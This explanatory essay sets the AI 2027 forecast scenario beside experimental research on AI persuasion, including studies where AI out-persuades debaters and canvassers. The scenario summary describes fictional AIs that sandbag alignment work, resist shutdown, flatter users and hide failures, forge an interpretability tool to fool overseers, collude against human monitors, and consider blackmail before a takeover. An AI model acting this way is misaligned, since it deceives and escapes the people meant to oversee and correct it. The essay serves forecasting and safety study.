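# Superhuman AI persuasion: the experimental evidence and the AI 2027 scenario

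## AI 2027 and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe, prefer or do. Since 2023, researchers have studied it in controlled experiments in which a person chats with an AI about, say, a tax policy, and the researchers measure how much the person's opinion changes. AI forecasters also care about persuasion because humans decide whether an AI system stays switched on, so a system whose aims conflicted with its makers' could gain a great deal by persuading them.

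In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative forecast that rests partly on this worry. The story starts in mid-2025 and has two endings. In one, a superintelligence, meaning an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, takes control partly by winning the trust of officials and the public.

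### The scenario up to October 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, broke with the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record in competitions, Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was a Harvard student. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's material to make it readable. The team worked forward one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, say that millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance.

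The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that is three to nine months ahead of its competitors and focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research. Its model Agent-1 makes the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026, and in January 2027 Agent-2 triples it. By then China's government has gathered its best researchers around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The theft strengthens the sense in Washington of an arms race, and the size of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent affects almost every later decision.

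Agent-3 arrives in March 2027 and writes code better than the best human engineers. It reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, so researchers can no longer check its thinking by reading it. It also flatters its users and sometimes covers up its failures. It does this less often as training goes on, but nobody at OpenBrain can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Its training rewarded success at tasks, but honesty only where the training process could check it. As a result, Agent-4 pursues AI progress and its own influence, avoids shutdown, and has almost no regard for what humans want. It quietly underperforms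 on the small part of alignment research (work on giving AI systems the intended goals) that might expose it. It also plans to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals.

OpenBrain catches Agent-4, though without conclusive proof. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their work on some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted deliberate sabotage. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, show Agent-4 thinking about deception and AI takeover in settings that give it no reason to. Either finding alone could be a quirk, but together they lead the safety team to write a memo and ask for Agent-4's suspension. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*.

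The public, already hostile to AI, is furious. The White House responds by creating the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials. Researchers tell the committee that Agent-4 may be misaligned, that the whole project now depends on it, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious risk of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise of more safety training, closer monitoring, and work at almost full speed. The story then splits into a "race" ending, which leads to Agent-5, and a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control.

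### The team's forecasts in late 2026

The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for all this, but never claimed that it would probably happen then. Its median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, the stage Agent-3 reaches, was 2030. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

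The forecasts then moved much earlier. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Kokotajlo and Dean, all judged in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

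The biggest cause was a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself, which puts reality five months ahead of the scenario on that measure. Others have moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that skill in other fields may depend on data that are slow to collect. Persuasion looks like one of those fields, because an AI can learn whether it has changed someone's mind only from people, and people take time to think. Automating AI research early therefore doesn't settle when, or whether,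 a system like Agent-5 would be extraordinarily persuasive.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Scholars disagree about what counts as persuasion. According to *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), some include every form of influence, even force and threats, while others include only appeals to reason. AI researchers usually compromise by counting any communication, except threats, that changes what another person believes, prefers or does, whether the methods are fair or unfair.

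Suppose an AI system wants an official to renew its contract. It might show the official accurate test results and explain why they matter. This is rational persuasion, or influence through evidence and sound argument. The system might instead appeal to the official's private fear of being blamed for losing to China. This is manipulation, which *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) defines as "intentionally and covertly influencing" a decision by exploiting weak points in how a person decides. Doctoring the test results would be deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief. Most of these taxonomies classify deception as a kind of manipulation. Threatening to publish the official's emails would be coercion. Under the definition in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), coercion works by threatening and imposing costs, so it changes the official's incentives, possibly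 without changing any of their beliefs about the contract.

The same source treats deception separately from persuasion because deception takes different skills. A deceiver has to keep a false story consistent and know what the target cannot check. An AI could be very good at arguing but poor at deceiving, so experiments on argument don't necessarily show how well a system can deceive.

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. A popular test is whether the influence bypasses the target's reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) lists cases where this test fails. Guilt-tripping someone into a donation fits the test well enough, but charm and peer pressure can be manipulative without bypassing reason. Taking another person's word for something involves no conscious reasoning, yet is unlikely to be manipulation. Many definitions also rest on intent and belief, which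 *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes are awkward to apply to an AI system.

Many experiments measure only how much people's opinions change. This is convenient, but the results don't show whether the AI used good evidence, flattery or invented facts. Even persuasion without deception or manipulation can leave a person worse off, because they may reason carefully from incomplete facts.

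### What "superhuman" could mean

In the weakest sense, a superhuman persuader is one that beats ordinary people, typically volunteers paid a modest sum to argue a case online. In a stronger sense, it must beat experts such as champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, ranks persuaders from the median human to the median professional, the peak human (such as Bill Clinton in person), and finally "genuinely superhuman" systems, which are meaningfully better in several important respects. Researchers' ordinary usage is closest to the expert sense, in which superhuman persuasion means persuading more effectively than the best human persuaders at the same task.

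The last four words matter because a system might beat every debater alive in a typed chat and still be a mediocre diplomat. Linch, who also counts relationship-building, mass campaigns and shaping what everyone takes for granted as persuasion, thinks current AI falls between the median human and the median professional overall, but grants that it beats experts in the laboratory.

An AI could be more persuasive than the best human experts without being able to convince anyone of anything, though popular discussion often jumps from the first claim to the second. Suppose the best human can move listeners 6 points on a 100-point scale and an AI can move them 9. The AI is superhuman by a wide margin, with an effect 50% larger, but most of its listeners still think roughly what they thought before.

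### How an experiment measures persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the method. Each participant first rated a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged into one agreement score. Software then randomly assigned the participant to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. The persuasive chats lasted a median of 14 minutes. Afterwards the participant rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

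Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as age and stubbornness, so a difference between them afterwards must come from the conversation or from chance. The control group has a neutral chat because people's answers drift when someone asks them the same question twice, and a pleasant chat may also shift them a little. Both groups experience these effects, but only one experiences the persuasion.

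In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 600 people, split them into three groups of 200, and ask how much they agree that their city should charge cars to enter the centre.

| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Human persuader | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Neutral chat (control) | 50 | 51 | +1 |

The AI's effect is the change in its group minus the change in the control group, which is 8 − 1 = 7 percentage points (pp). The human's effect is 5 − 1 = 4 pp. Published studies usually estimate these effects with a regression that adjusts for each person's starting score, but the logic is the same.

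Another sample of 600 people would give slightly different averages, and a confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If individual changes have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between two groups of 200 is 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 2 points. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.9 points. For the AI, it runs from 3.1 to 10.9. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so the AI very probably persuaded people.

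It is harder to tell whether the AI out-persuaded the human. The gap between them is 3 pp, with an interval from −0.9 to 6.9, which includes zero. With 800 people in each group, the same gap would have an interval from 1 to 5, and the AI's lead would be clear. Comparing persuaders therefore takes many conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 with each class of human persuader.

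A study can correctly report the same result as "3 points more" or "75% more persuasive". An average shift of 7 points might mean that everybody moved 7 points, or that one person in ten moved 70 and the rest didn't move.

Researchers who analyse their data in enough different ways will find a result that appears to support their hypothesis. Preregistration limits this by having them publicly file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect any data. Dropouts can also bias the results. If people who dislike a persuader quit halfway, those who remain will look more persuaded than the original group was. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, between 3.5% and 5% of matched participants left without giving a final answer, and in two of the experiments the rate differed between groups. The team therefore recalculated its main comparison under unfavourable assumptions about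 who had left, and the AI still had an advantage.

### From a score to the world

Giving money, signing a petition or voting is harder than moving a slider, and an argument that shifts opinions may not change behaviour. Experimenters therefore sometimes record an action as well, and the effect in percentage points is then usually the difference in the share of people who act. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and measured the percentage given. This is real behaviour, but Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low, and Linch doubts that we can learn much about larger donations from fractions of a pound.

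The timing of the measurement matters as much. A score taken a minute after the chat captures the effect at or near its peak. To learn what lasts, researchers have to survey the same people again weeks or months later, and those who respond may differ from those who don't. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after roughly five to ten months and found that most of the shift in attitudes had gone. They had not preregistered that follow-up, so it deserves a little less weight than the main experiments.

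The widest gap is between laboratory studies and persuasion in ordinary life. Researchers pay participants in online studies to keep reading, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory must first get people's attention and then compete with friends, newspapers and rival campaigns. This suggests that laboratory studies overstate real effects. But they can also understate them, because ethics rules stop researchers from letting an AI lie about who it is or exploit someone's private troubles, which a malicious operator would be willing to do. Researchers can also learn little from a single chat with a stranger about how much an adviser could influence people who consult it every day for months.

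*AI 2027* is at the far end of each of these distinctions. Its Oversight Committee has to act, the consequences are enormous, and its members deal with the company's AI over a long period. The committee is also small, and even a very precise average over a thousand paid volunteers can be a poor guide to what one official will do.

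## Where AI 2027 relies on people being persuaded

At nine points in *AI 2027*, seven in the race ending and two in the slowdown ending, people go along with something that gives AI systems more power or a better reputation. The first is the Oversight Committee's vote. How much persuasive skill an AI needs at each point depends on how close people already were to agreeing, and at some points humans do all the persuading.

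### The race ending

1. In October 2027 the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, after hearing both sides of the case from humans. The chief executive, whose compromise wins, only pretends to be neutral. AI systems have helped to prepare the ground, because OpenBrain has consulted Agent-3 on strategy for months, and Agent-3 gives reassuring answers about the AI race. But the vote itself takes no persuasive skill from an AI. In the slowdown ending the same committee votes 6–4 the other way, under public pressure and out of fear of misalignment, so two changed minds separate human extinction from survival.

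2. In November, Agent-5 controls what evidence the Committee sees. It has the company's emails and Slack messages, so it knows which findings would alarm the members and makes sure that none appear. It also supplies reassuring evidence, including a fake interpretability tool, a program that supposedly reads a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Other AIs are supposed to be monitoring Agent-5, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are obsolete, Agent-4 is colluding with it, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system. The team says that persuading the Committee isn't especially difficult, because the members decided "months ago" that things were probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. By the scenario's own dates they decided only a month earlier, which is a short record to trust. The forgery takes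 superhuman skill, but the talking doesn't.

3. The President then turns down a pause. DeepCent is three months behind, and Chinese safety researchers have frightened the General Secretary with their case for misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he nods. Agent-5 takes no direct part, although its dazzling prototypes of what it could do with more freedom have helped to make OpenBrain so confident.

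4. From December, Agent-5 advises cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. It appears on video as a charismatic avatar, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Its advice is excellent, but it plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests. It also trades favours, for example by telling an official what a certain senator wants and suggesting that they work together. It mostly follows the rules, though it might blackmail a stubborn official if it were extremely sure of not being caught. Officials who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who do. This takes the skill of a first-rate adviser, and officials' dependence on that adviser does much of the rest.

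5. By mid-2028 the public has come round. In July 2027, 25% of Americans approved of OpenBrain and 60% disapproved. A year later Agent-5 is available to everyone, the economy is booming, new medicines arrive weekly, and politicians are generous to people who lose their jobs. These benefits are real. Even the safety case behind the public release, which shows that Agent-5 would refuse malicious requests from bad actors, is true. Satisfying the public therefore takes good government more than good arguments. But Agent-5 also wins over people who still suspect it, who often "mellow out after long conversations" because it is so lovable and wise. Changing settled minds in this way takes a lot of skill.

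6. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons, including hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. It promises weapons that can resist them within months. The commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. The two systems have already agreed to support each other against the humans, so neither exposes the other. Their warnings also help to make themselves true, since both countries are full of new weapons by 2029. Generals who already fear a rival are an easy audience, and a human arms manufacturer could make much the same case.

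7. By early 2030 the AIs have achieved "total capture of government and media". The two countries have signed a peace treaty and replaced their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly inherits the old systems' goals. When its factories need the land where people live, it easily gets permission to expand, and a few months later it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Money explains some of the permission, as early investors have become trillionaires and everyone else has a luxurious basic income. Trust also grows with each week that passes without treachery. The scenario doesn't show how the AIs captured the media, so it is hard to judge how much persuasive skill this took, but the plot asks for more here than anywhere else.

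### The slowdown ending

In this ending OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of models called Safer. The first of these reason in English that researchers can read. By February 2028 Safer-3, given a state's resources, could easily beat the best human organisations, such as the CIA, at mass influence campaigns. Its campaigns would also be cheaper, faster and harder to trace. Nobody in the story orders such a campaign outright, but persuasion matters at two points.

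8. In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of the superintelligent Safer-4, with secret instructions to improve public sentiment about AI. Two months earlier OpenBrain's net approval was around −20%, and by autumn people feel optimistic. The instructions may have helped, but so did a treaty with China that both publics welcomed. The plot would work without any persuasion here.

9. Chinese leaders come to trust DeepCent-2, which is misaligned. They were wary at first, but it advises the government, works in the military and produces "mountains of convincing evidence" that it is trustworthy. American diplomats warn them, and offer tests that Safer-4 has designed. The Chinese have older models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. When the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged them, the conversation goes nowhere. DeepCent-2 then secretly sells out its government in a deal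 with Safer-4. As with the fake tool in step 2, this depends more on forged evidence than on eloquence.

The Oversight Committee does restrict one use of AI persuasion. Safer-3 could be the world's best campaign adviser, and a presidential election is coming. The members back different candidates, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI, so nobody can get campaign advice in secret. They agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle on any other arrangement. But the secret instructions in step 8 may undermine this rule, because the Vice President belongs to the administration that pushed AI forward, and a public that feels better about AI is probably more likely to vote for him. He trails badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily.

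### The "Superpersuasion" box

The team expected readers to doubt all this, and responded in a box headed "Superpersuasion". There it says it is "intentionally not claiming" that a superintelligent AI could convince any human of anything. It answers "Well, maybe!" to the question of whether an AI could type some text that makes a person betray their country. But it isn't sure that even a superintelligence could do this to a typical individual, so it leaves such feats out of the story.

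AI 2027 mentions the AI Box experiment in a footnote. In this game, one person plays an AI confined to a computer and tries to talk another person into releasing it. The team finds it amazing that anyone lets the AI out, since the other player only has to refuse. Some people have won as the AI and others have lost. Because a human plays the AI and nothing real is at stake, the game is weak evidence of how persuasive a machine would be or how officials would respond.

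According to the team, Agent-5 instead does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, very well. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's, and it predicts new developments better and reacts to them faster than human lobbyists do. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why they should trust it, and it can produce arguments and evidence for that story at superhuman speed. These people also have other worries, such as the opposition party, voters, jobs and China. The team says the scenario would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, strategy and charisma as "a typical corporate lobbyist". Because Agent-5 is much better than the best lobbyists, the team thinks the scenario probably understates the power of superhuman persuasion.

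Speaking only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that the team debated whether to include superpersuasion and ended up "weakly predicting it's possible". He argues, among other things, that nothing about the most charismatic human marks a natural limit. He thinks persuasion would speed things up, because an AI can use it before it has any robots. But he also calls the scenario "overdetermined", meaning it has more causes than it needs, so assuming superpersuasion is impossible wouldn't change it much.

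### Which steps survive with ordinary lobbying

The team imagines an Agent-5 with a typical lobbyist's political skill. But Alexander seems to assume only that no AI can go far beyond the best humans, so his Agent-5 could still be as charming as Bill Clinton. In both versions, Agent-5 keeps its other abilities, including its genius for AI research.

Steps 1 and 3 work under either assumption, because humans do the persuading. But step 3 is less secure than it looks. In October, the argument for racing was that a unilateral pause would give China the lead. A month later, China offers to pause too, on generous terms that most Americans want to discuss. A president might well refuse, but if he accepted, the scenario could not continue as written.

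Step 6 also remains plausible, since the argument is an old one and the audience is receptive. So does most of step 5, because prosperity pleases the public without any lobbying. A typical lobbyist probably wouldn't win over committed critics of AI, and even Clinton might convert only some of them. But the scenario doesn't depend on changing the critics' minds, because everyone else is already laughing at them.

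Steps 2 and 9 would still work without superhuman persuasion, but only because they don't depend on lobbying. An Agent-5 with mediocre social skills could still build the fake interpretability tool. If it couldn't forge evidence, it would probably leave more warning signs like those that led to the safety team's memo about Agent-4, and two changed votes would be enough to stop it. The AI 2027 team's claim holds for these steps only because they rely on superhuman deception instead.

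Step 4 is the hardest to judge. Agent-5 spends hours a day with most of the key decision-makers, while a typical lobbyist gets occasional meetings. Officials also know whose interests a lobbyist represents, whereas Agent-5 can advise both sides of a deal it is arranging. An ordinary lobbyist with that much access would also be powerful, so Agent-5 could succeed without exceptional charm. But its advice must be good enough that officials come to rely on it without checking. If they regularly sought a second opinion from someone equally capable, ordinary lobbying probably wouldn't be enough.

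Step 7 fails, since industries with plenty of ordinary lobbyists still face regulators, lawsuits and hostile journalists, and don't achieve total capture of anything. Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, has suggested that a superintelligence could do better, with copies of Agent-5 all over the internet nudging people according to their individual emotional triggers. This would help explain how the AIs captured the media, but it is speculation, and it relies on extraordinary persuasive power, which, according to the box, the story doesn't require.

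Consensus-1 may not need permission by 2030. Everyone in the story knows that the AIs could overpower humanity, so a refusal would probably have changed only how the takeover happened. In that sense Alexander is right that the ending is overdetermined. In late 2027, though, the outcome is still open. Agent-5 rejects an open coup in December because humans could still probably "pull the plug", and it gains the means to overpower them only because people hand over factories and weapons in 2028. Until then, it must get people's cooperation somehow.

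That cooperation has several causes. Alexander expects governments to back rapid automation partly because AIs will be good at politics, but also because holding back while China races ahead could mean growing at 25% a year instead of 50%. Still, the early steps are not certain. If steps 1 to 4 each had an 80% chance of happening and were independent, all four would happen only 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the time. The real figure should be higher, because each step makes the next one easier. But steps 1, 2, 3 and 6 all rely heavily on fear of China or the wish to beat it. Anything that eased the rivalry would weaken them all at once, which makes the plot more fragile than "overdetermined" suggests.

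### Objections to the plot's politics

Most critics of *AI 2027* have focused on its speed, but a few have questioned how people behave in it. Max Harms largely agrees with the forecast in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as his own opinion, and he expects humans to lose control of the Earth mostly in 2028. But he objects to the scenario having a single front-runner whose competitors are three or more months behind. Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are closer together than that, and researchers who move between them take ideas with them.

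A later scenario of this kind, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. This competition would make persuasion easier at step 1, because company leaders would have even more reason to vote against a pause if they could lose their lead within weeks. It could make persuasion harder at steps 2 and 4, because the government could ask a competitor's AI to examine Agent-5's evidence or advice.

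Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, bases his criticism on this second possibility. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he points out that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. He proposes that people run their own AI, loyal to them, on their own devices to analyse what a persuasive AI tells them. This could work even if their AI were slightly less capable than the persuader. He concedes that getting everyone to adopt one would be very difficult on the scenario's schedule, but he thinks it might be enough to equip politicians, civil servants and key people in companies. Many of them, in his experience, already consult several AIs. He also wants a more fragmented information ecosystem, so that no single system can shape what everyone hears.

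His proposal bears most directly on step 4, where officials rely on one adviser. It would also help at step 2 if the second AI could inspect the fake tool and had no stake in the result. Two events in the scenario may count against the proposal. In the race ending, the only other system capable of understanding Agent-5 is DeepCent-2, which makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 sees through DeepCent-2, but Chinese leaders dismiss the warning because it comes from their rival. So a second AI helps only if it is honest and its users have reason to believe that it is. American officials would find it easier to trust an AI from a competing American company than Chinese leaders find it to trust an American AI.

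The opposite objection is that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would not let the Committee vote to slow down. One of the scenario's writers has called a similar challenge a good objection and offered a few answers. Agent-4 may be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at corporate politics. If it does have the political skill to get its way, the race ending follows and the slowdown ending becomes less plausible. The Committee might also decide in secret and lock Agent-4's shared memory before it finds out, but the members would have to hide the plan from Agent-4 while it runs the company's cybersecurity.

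## AI against human persuaders in controlled conversations

The *AI 2027* team thinks a typical lobbyist's skill would be enough for its scenario. Part of that skill is persuading someone in a single conversation, which researchers have tested by giving AI systems and people the same persuasive task and comparing the results. Until 2025, AI roughly matched ordinary people. In 2026 it beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers, though only in short typed chats with strangers.

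### Parity with ordinary people, 2023 to 2025

Early comparisons used single written messages. In 2023, Bai and colleagues found that arguments by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on issues such as smoking bans were as persuasive as human ones. In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, using 56 claims about 28 issues on which few people have firm views, such as the regulation of AI companions. For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author, and Anthropic's models wrote arguments of the same length. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again.

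Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, persuaded readers about as much as arguments written by humans. The human arguments scored slightly higher, but the gap was small enough to be chance. Most readers' views shifted by one point or not at all.

The human writers had no particular training in persuasion, so a professional speechwriter might have beaten the AI. But the team also averaged Claude's scores over four prompts. The most effective one allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and an unscrupulous operator would have used only that one.

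*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in back-and-forth debates. Each of the 900 participants debated either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4 for about ten minutes, on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Software assigned the question and the side each participant argued. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition on a five-point scale before and after the debate.

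With those personal details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents who lacked them. It raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%, with an interval from 26% to 161%. Odds of 1.81 to 1 are a probability of 1.81/2.81, so when GPT-4 and a human debater weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 would be the more persuasive one about 64% of the time. Without the details, its advantage in odds shrank to 22%, with an interval that included zero. Human debaters who received the details did no better than those who didn't.

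The original article concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. In their *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported that this claim did not hold after a recalculation. If the data made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed between GPT-4 with and without it would occur about 7% of the time. They had first calculated 4%, which is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The correction does not change the finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters.

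GPT-4 won despite some disadvantages. The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, while people wrote more, and about three in four of its opponents correctly guessed that it was an AI. But the margin was modest, about 0.36 of a point on the five-point scale. In every other condition, participants on average ended up further from their opponent's side than they began, probably because having to argue for a position hardens people's views. Part of GPT-4's success was therefore that it didn't move people further from its side.

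*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the experiments available by May 2025 that met its criteria. There were only seven, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons between AI and people. It converted each comparison into Hedges' g, which is the AI's average result minus the humans', divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The pooled g was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, AI's lead is half a point, which is practically nothing.

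This average is weak evidence about current systems. Seven of the 12 comparisons used one-off messages, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. The newest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results also varied a lot, and the team estimated that about 76% of the variation came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

When Hölbling and colleagues adjusted for model, topic and format together, the estimated effect was much larger for conversations than for one-off messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that such differences explain why the newest studies, which use the best models in live conversation, find AI pulling ahead of humans. He may be right, but the adjusted analysis is weak evidence for it. It estimates the effects of five factors from only 12 data points, and the team warns that it may fit noise. It also implies,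 implausibly, that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4.

### Four experiments against experts

Hackenburg and colleagues gave human persuaders a much better chance of beating AI than any earlier team had. Most of them work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They published the results in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, and have since revised and retitled the paper. The AI persuaders were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's Grok 4.20.

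The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. The team told every model to persuade by supplying information, because its earlier research had found this instruction most effective. It then recruited increasingly strong human competitors.

The weakest group was 132 people from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They earned £12 an hour, and the best tenth received a £10 bonus.

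To find out whether some amateurs are naturally persuasive, the researchers ran an elimination tournament. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of participants. The researchers invited back roughly the best tenth, and 87 of them competed against AI. This time the top four won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250, and everyone earned a bonus for each conversation. The bonus was £15 multiplied by the person's persuasiveness relative to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50. The average bonus was about £8.

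The researchers also hired 56 elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They received the same bonuses as the tournament winners. They chose the ten proposals by voting for the ones they expected to argue best, and had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and around five practice conversations.

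In the second experiment, 43 of these debaters returned for a rematch after two four-hour coaching sessions. The coaching software let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

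| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect against control (pp) | AI's lead (pp), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI was more persuasive than every human group. It moved people by about 13 points on average, nearly three times as much as random laypeople and about 55% more than the debaters. It also converted 48% of people who initially opposed a proposal, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Some people would probably have changed their answers after a neutral chat too, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48% itself.

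The debaters improved less with coaching than the table suggests. Their effect rose by 1.0 pp, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped at all. The AI's 4.6 pp lead over uncoached debaters uses its average across all three experiments, but its 4.1 pp lead over coached debaters uses its result in the second experiment alone. The AI's lead over uncoached debaters was 6.0 pp in the first experiment, where they faced each other. The AI lost its lead over coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

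AI led on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp, and in 45 of the 49 subgroups. The lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the proposal, at 8.7 pp for a fairly hostile participant and 3.7 pp for a fairly friendly one. This is partly because someone who already rates a proposal at 85 out of 100 can move only 15 points further.

### Could a single brilliant human have won?

Because a group's average can hide an exceptional persuader, the researchers estimated an effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates, with the coached debaters counted twice. The highest was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9 pp. From the spread within each group, they calculated that a new recruit to any of these groups would have less than a one in a thousand chance of beating the AI.

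That probability looks more precise than the data allow. Each uncoached debater held only about 18 conversations. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of one debater's average is 20/√18, or about 4.7 points, which is as large as the AI's lead. The researchers dealt with this noise by pulling each estimate towards its group's average, which is sensible but would also make an exceptionally persuasive debater look more ordinary. The calculation assumes that skill follows a bell curve. For the uncoached debaters, it also uses a borrowed figure for the spread in skill, because their own data showed no measurable differences between them.

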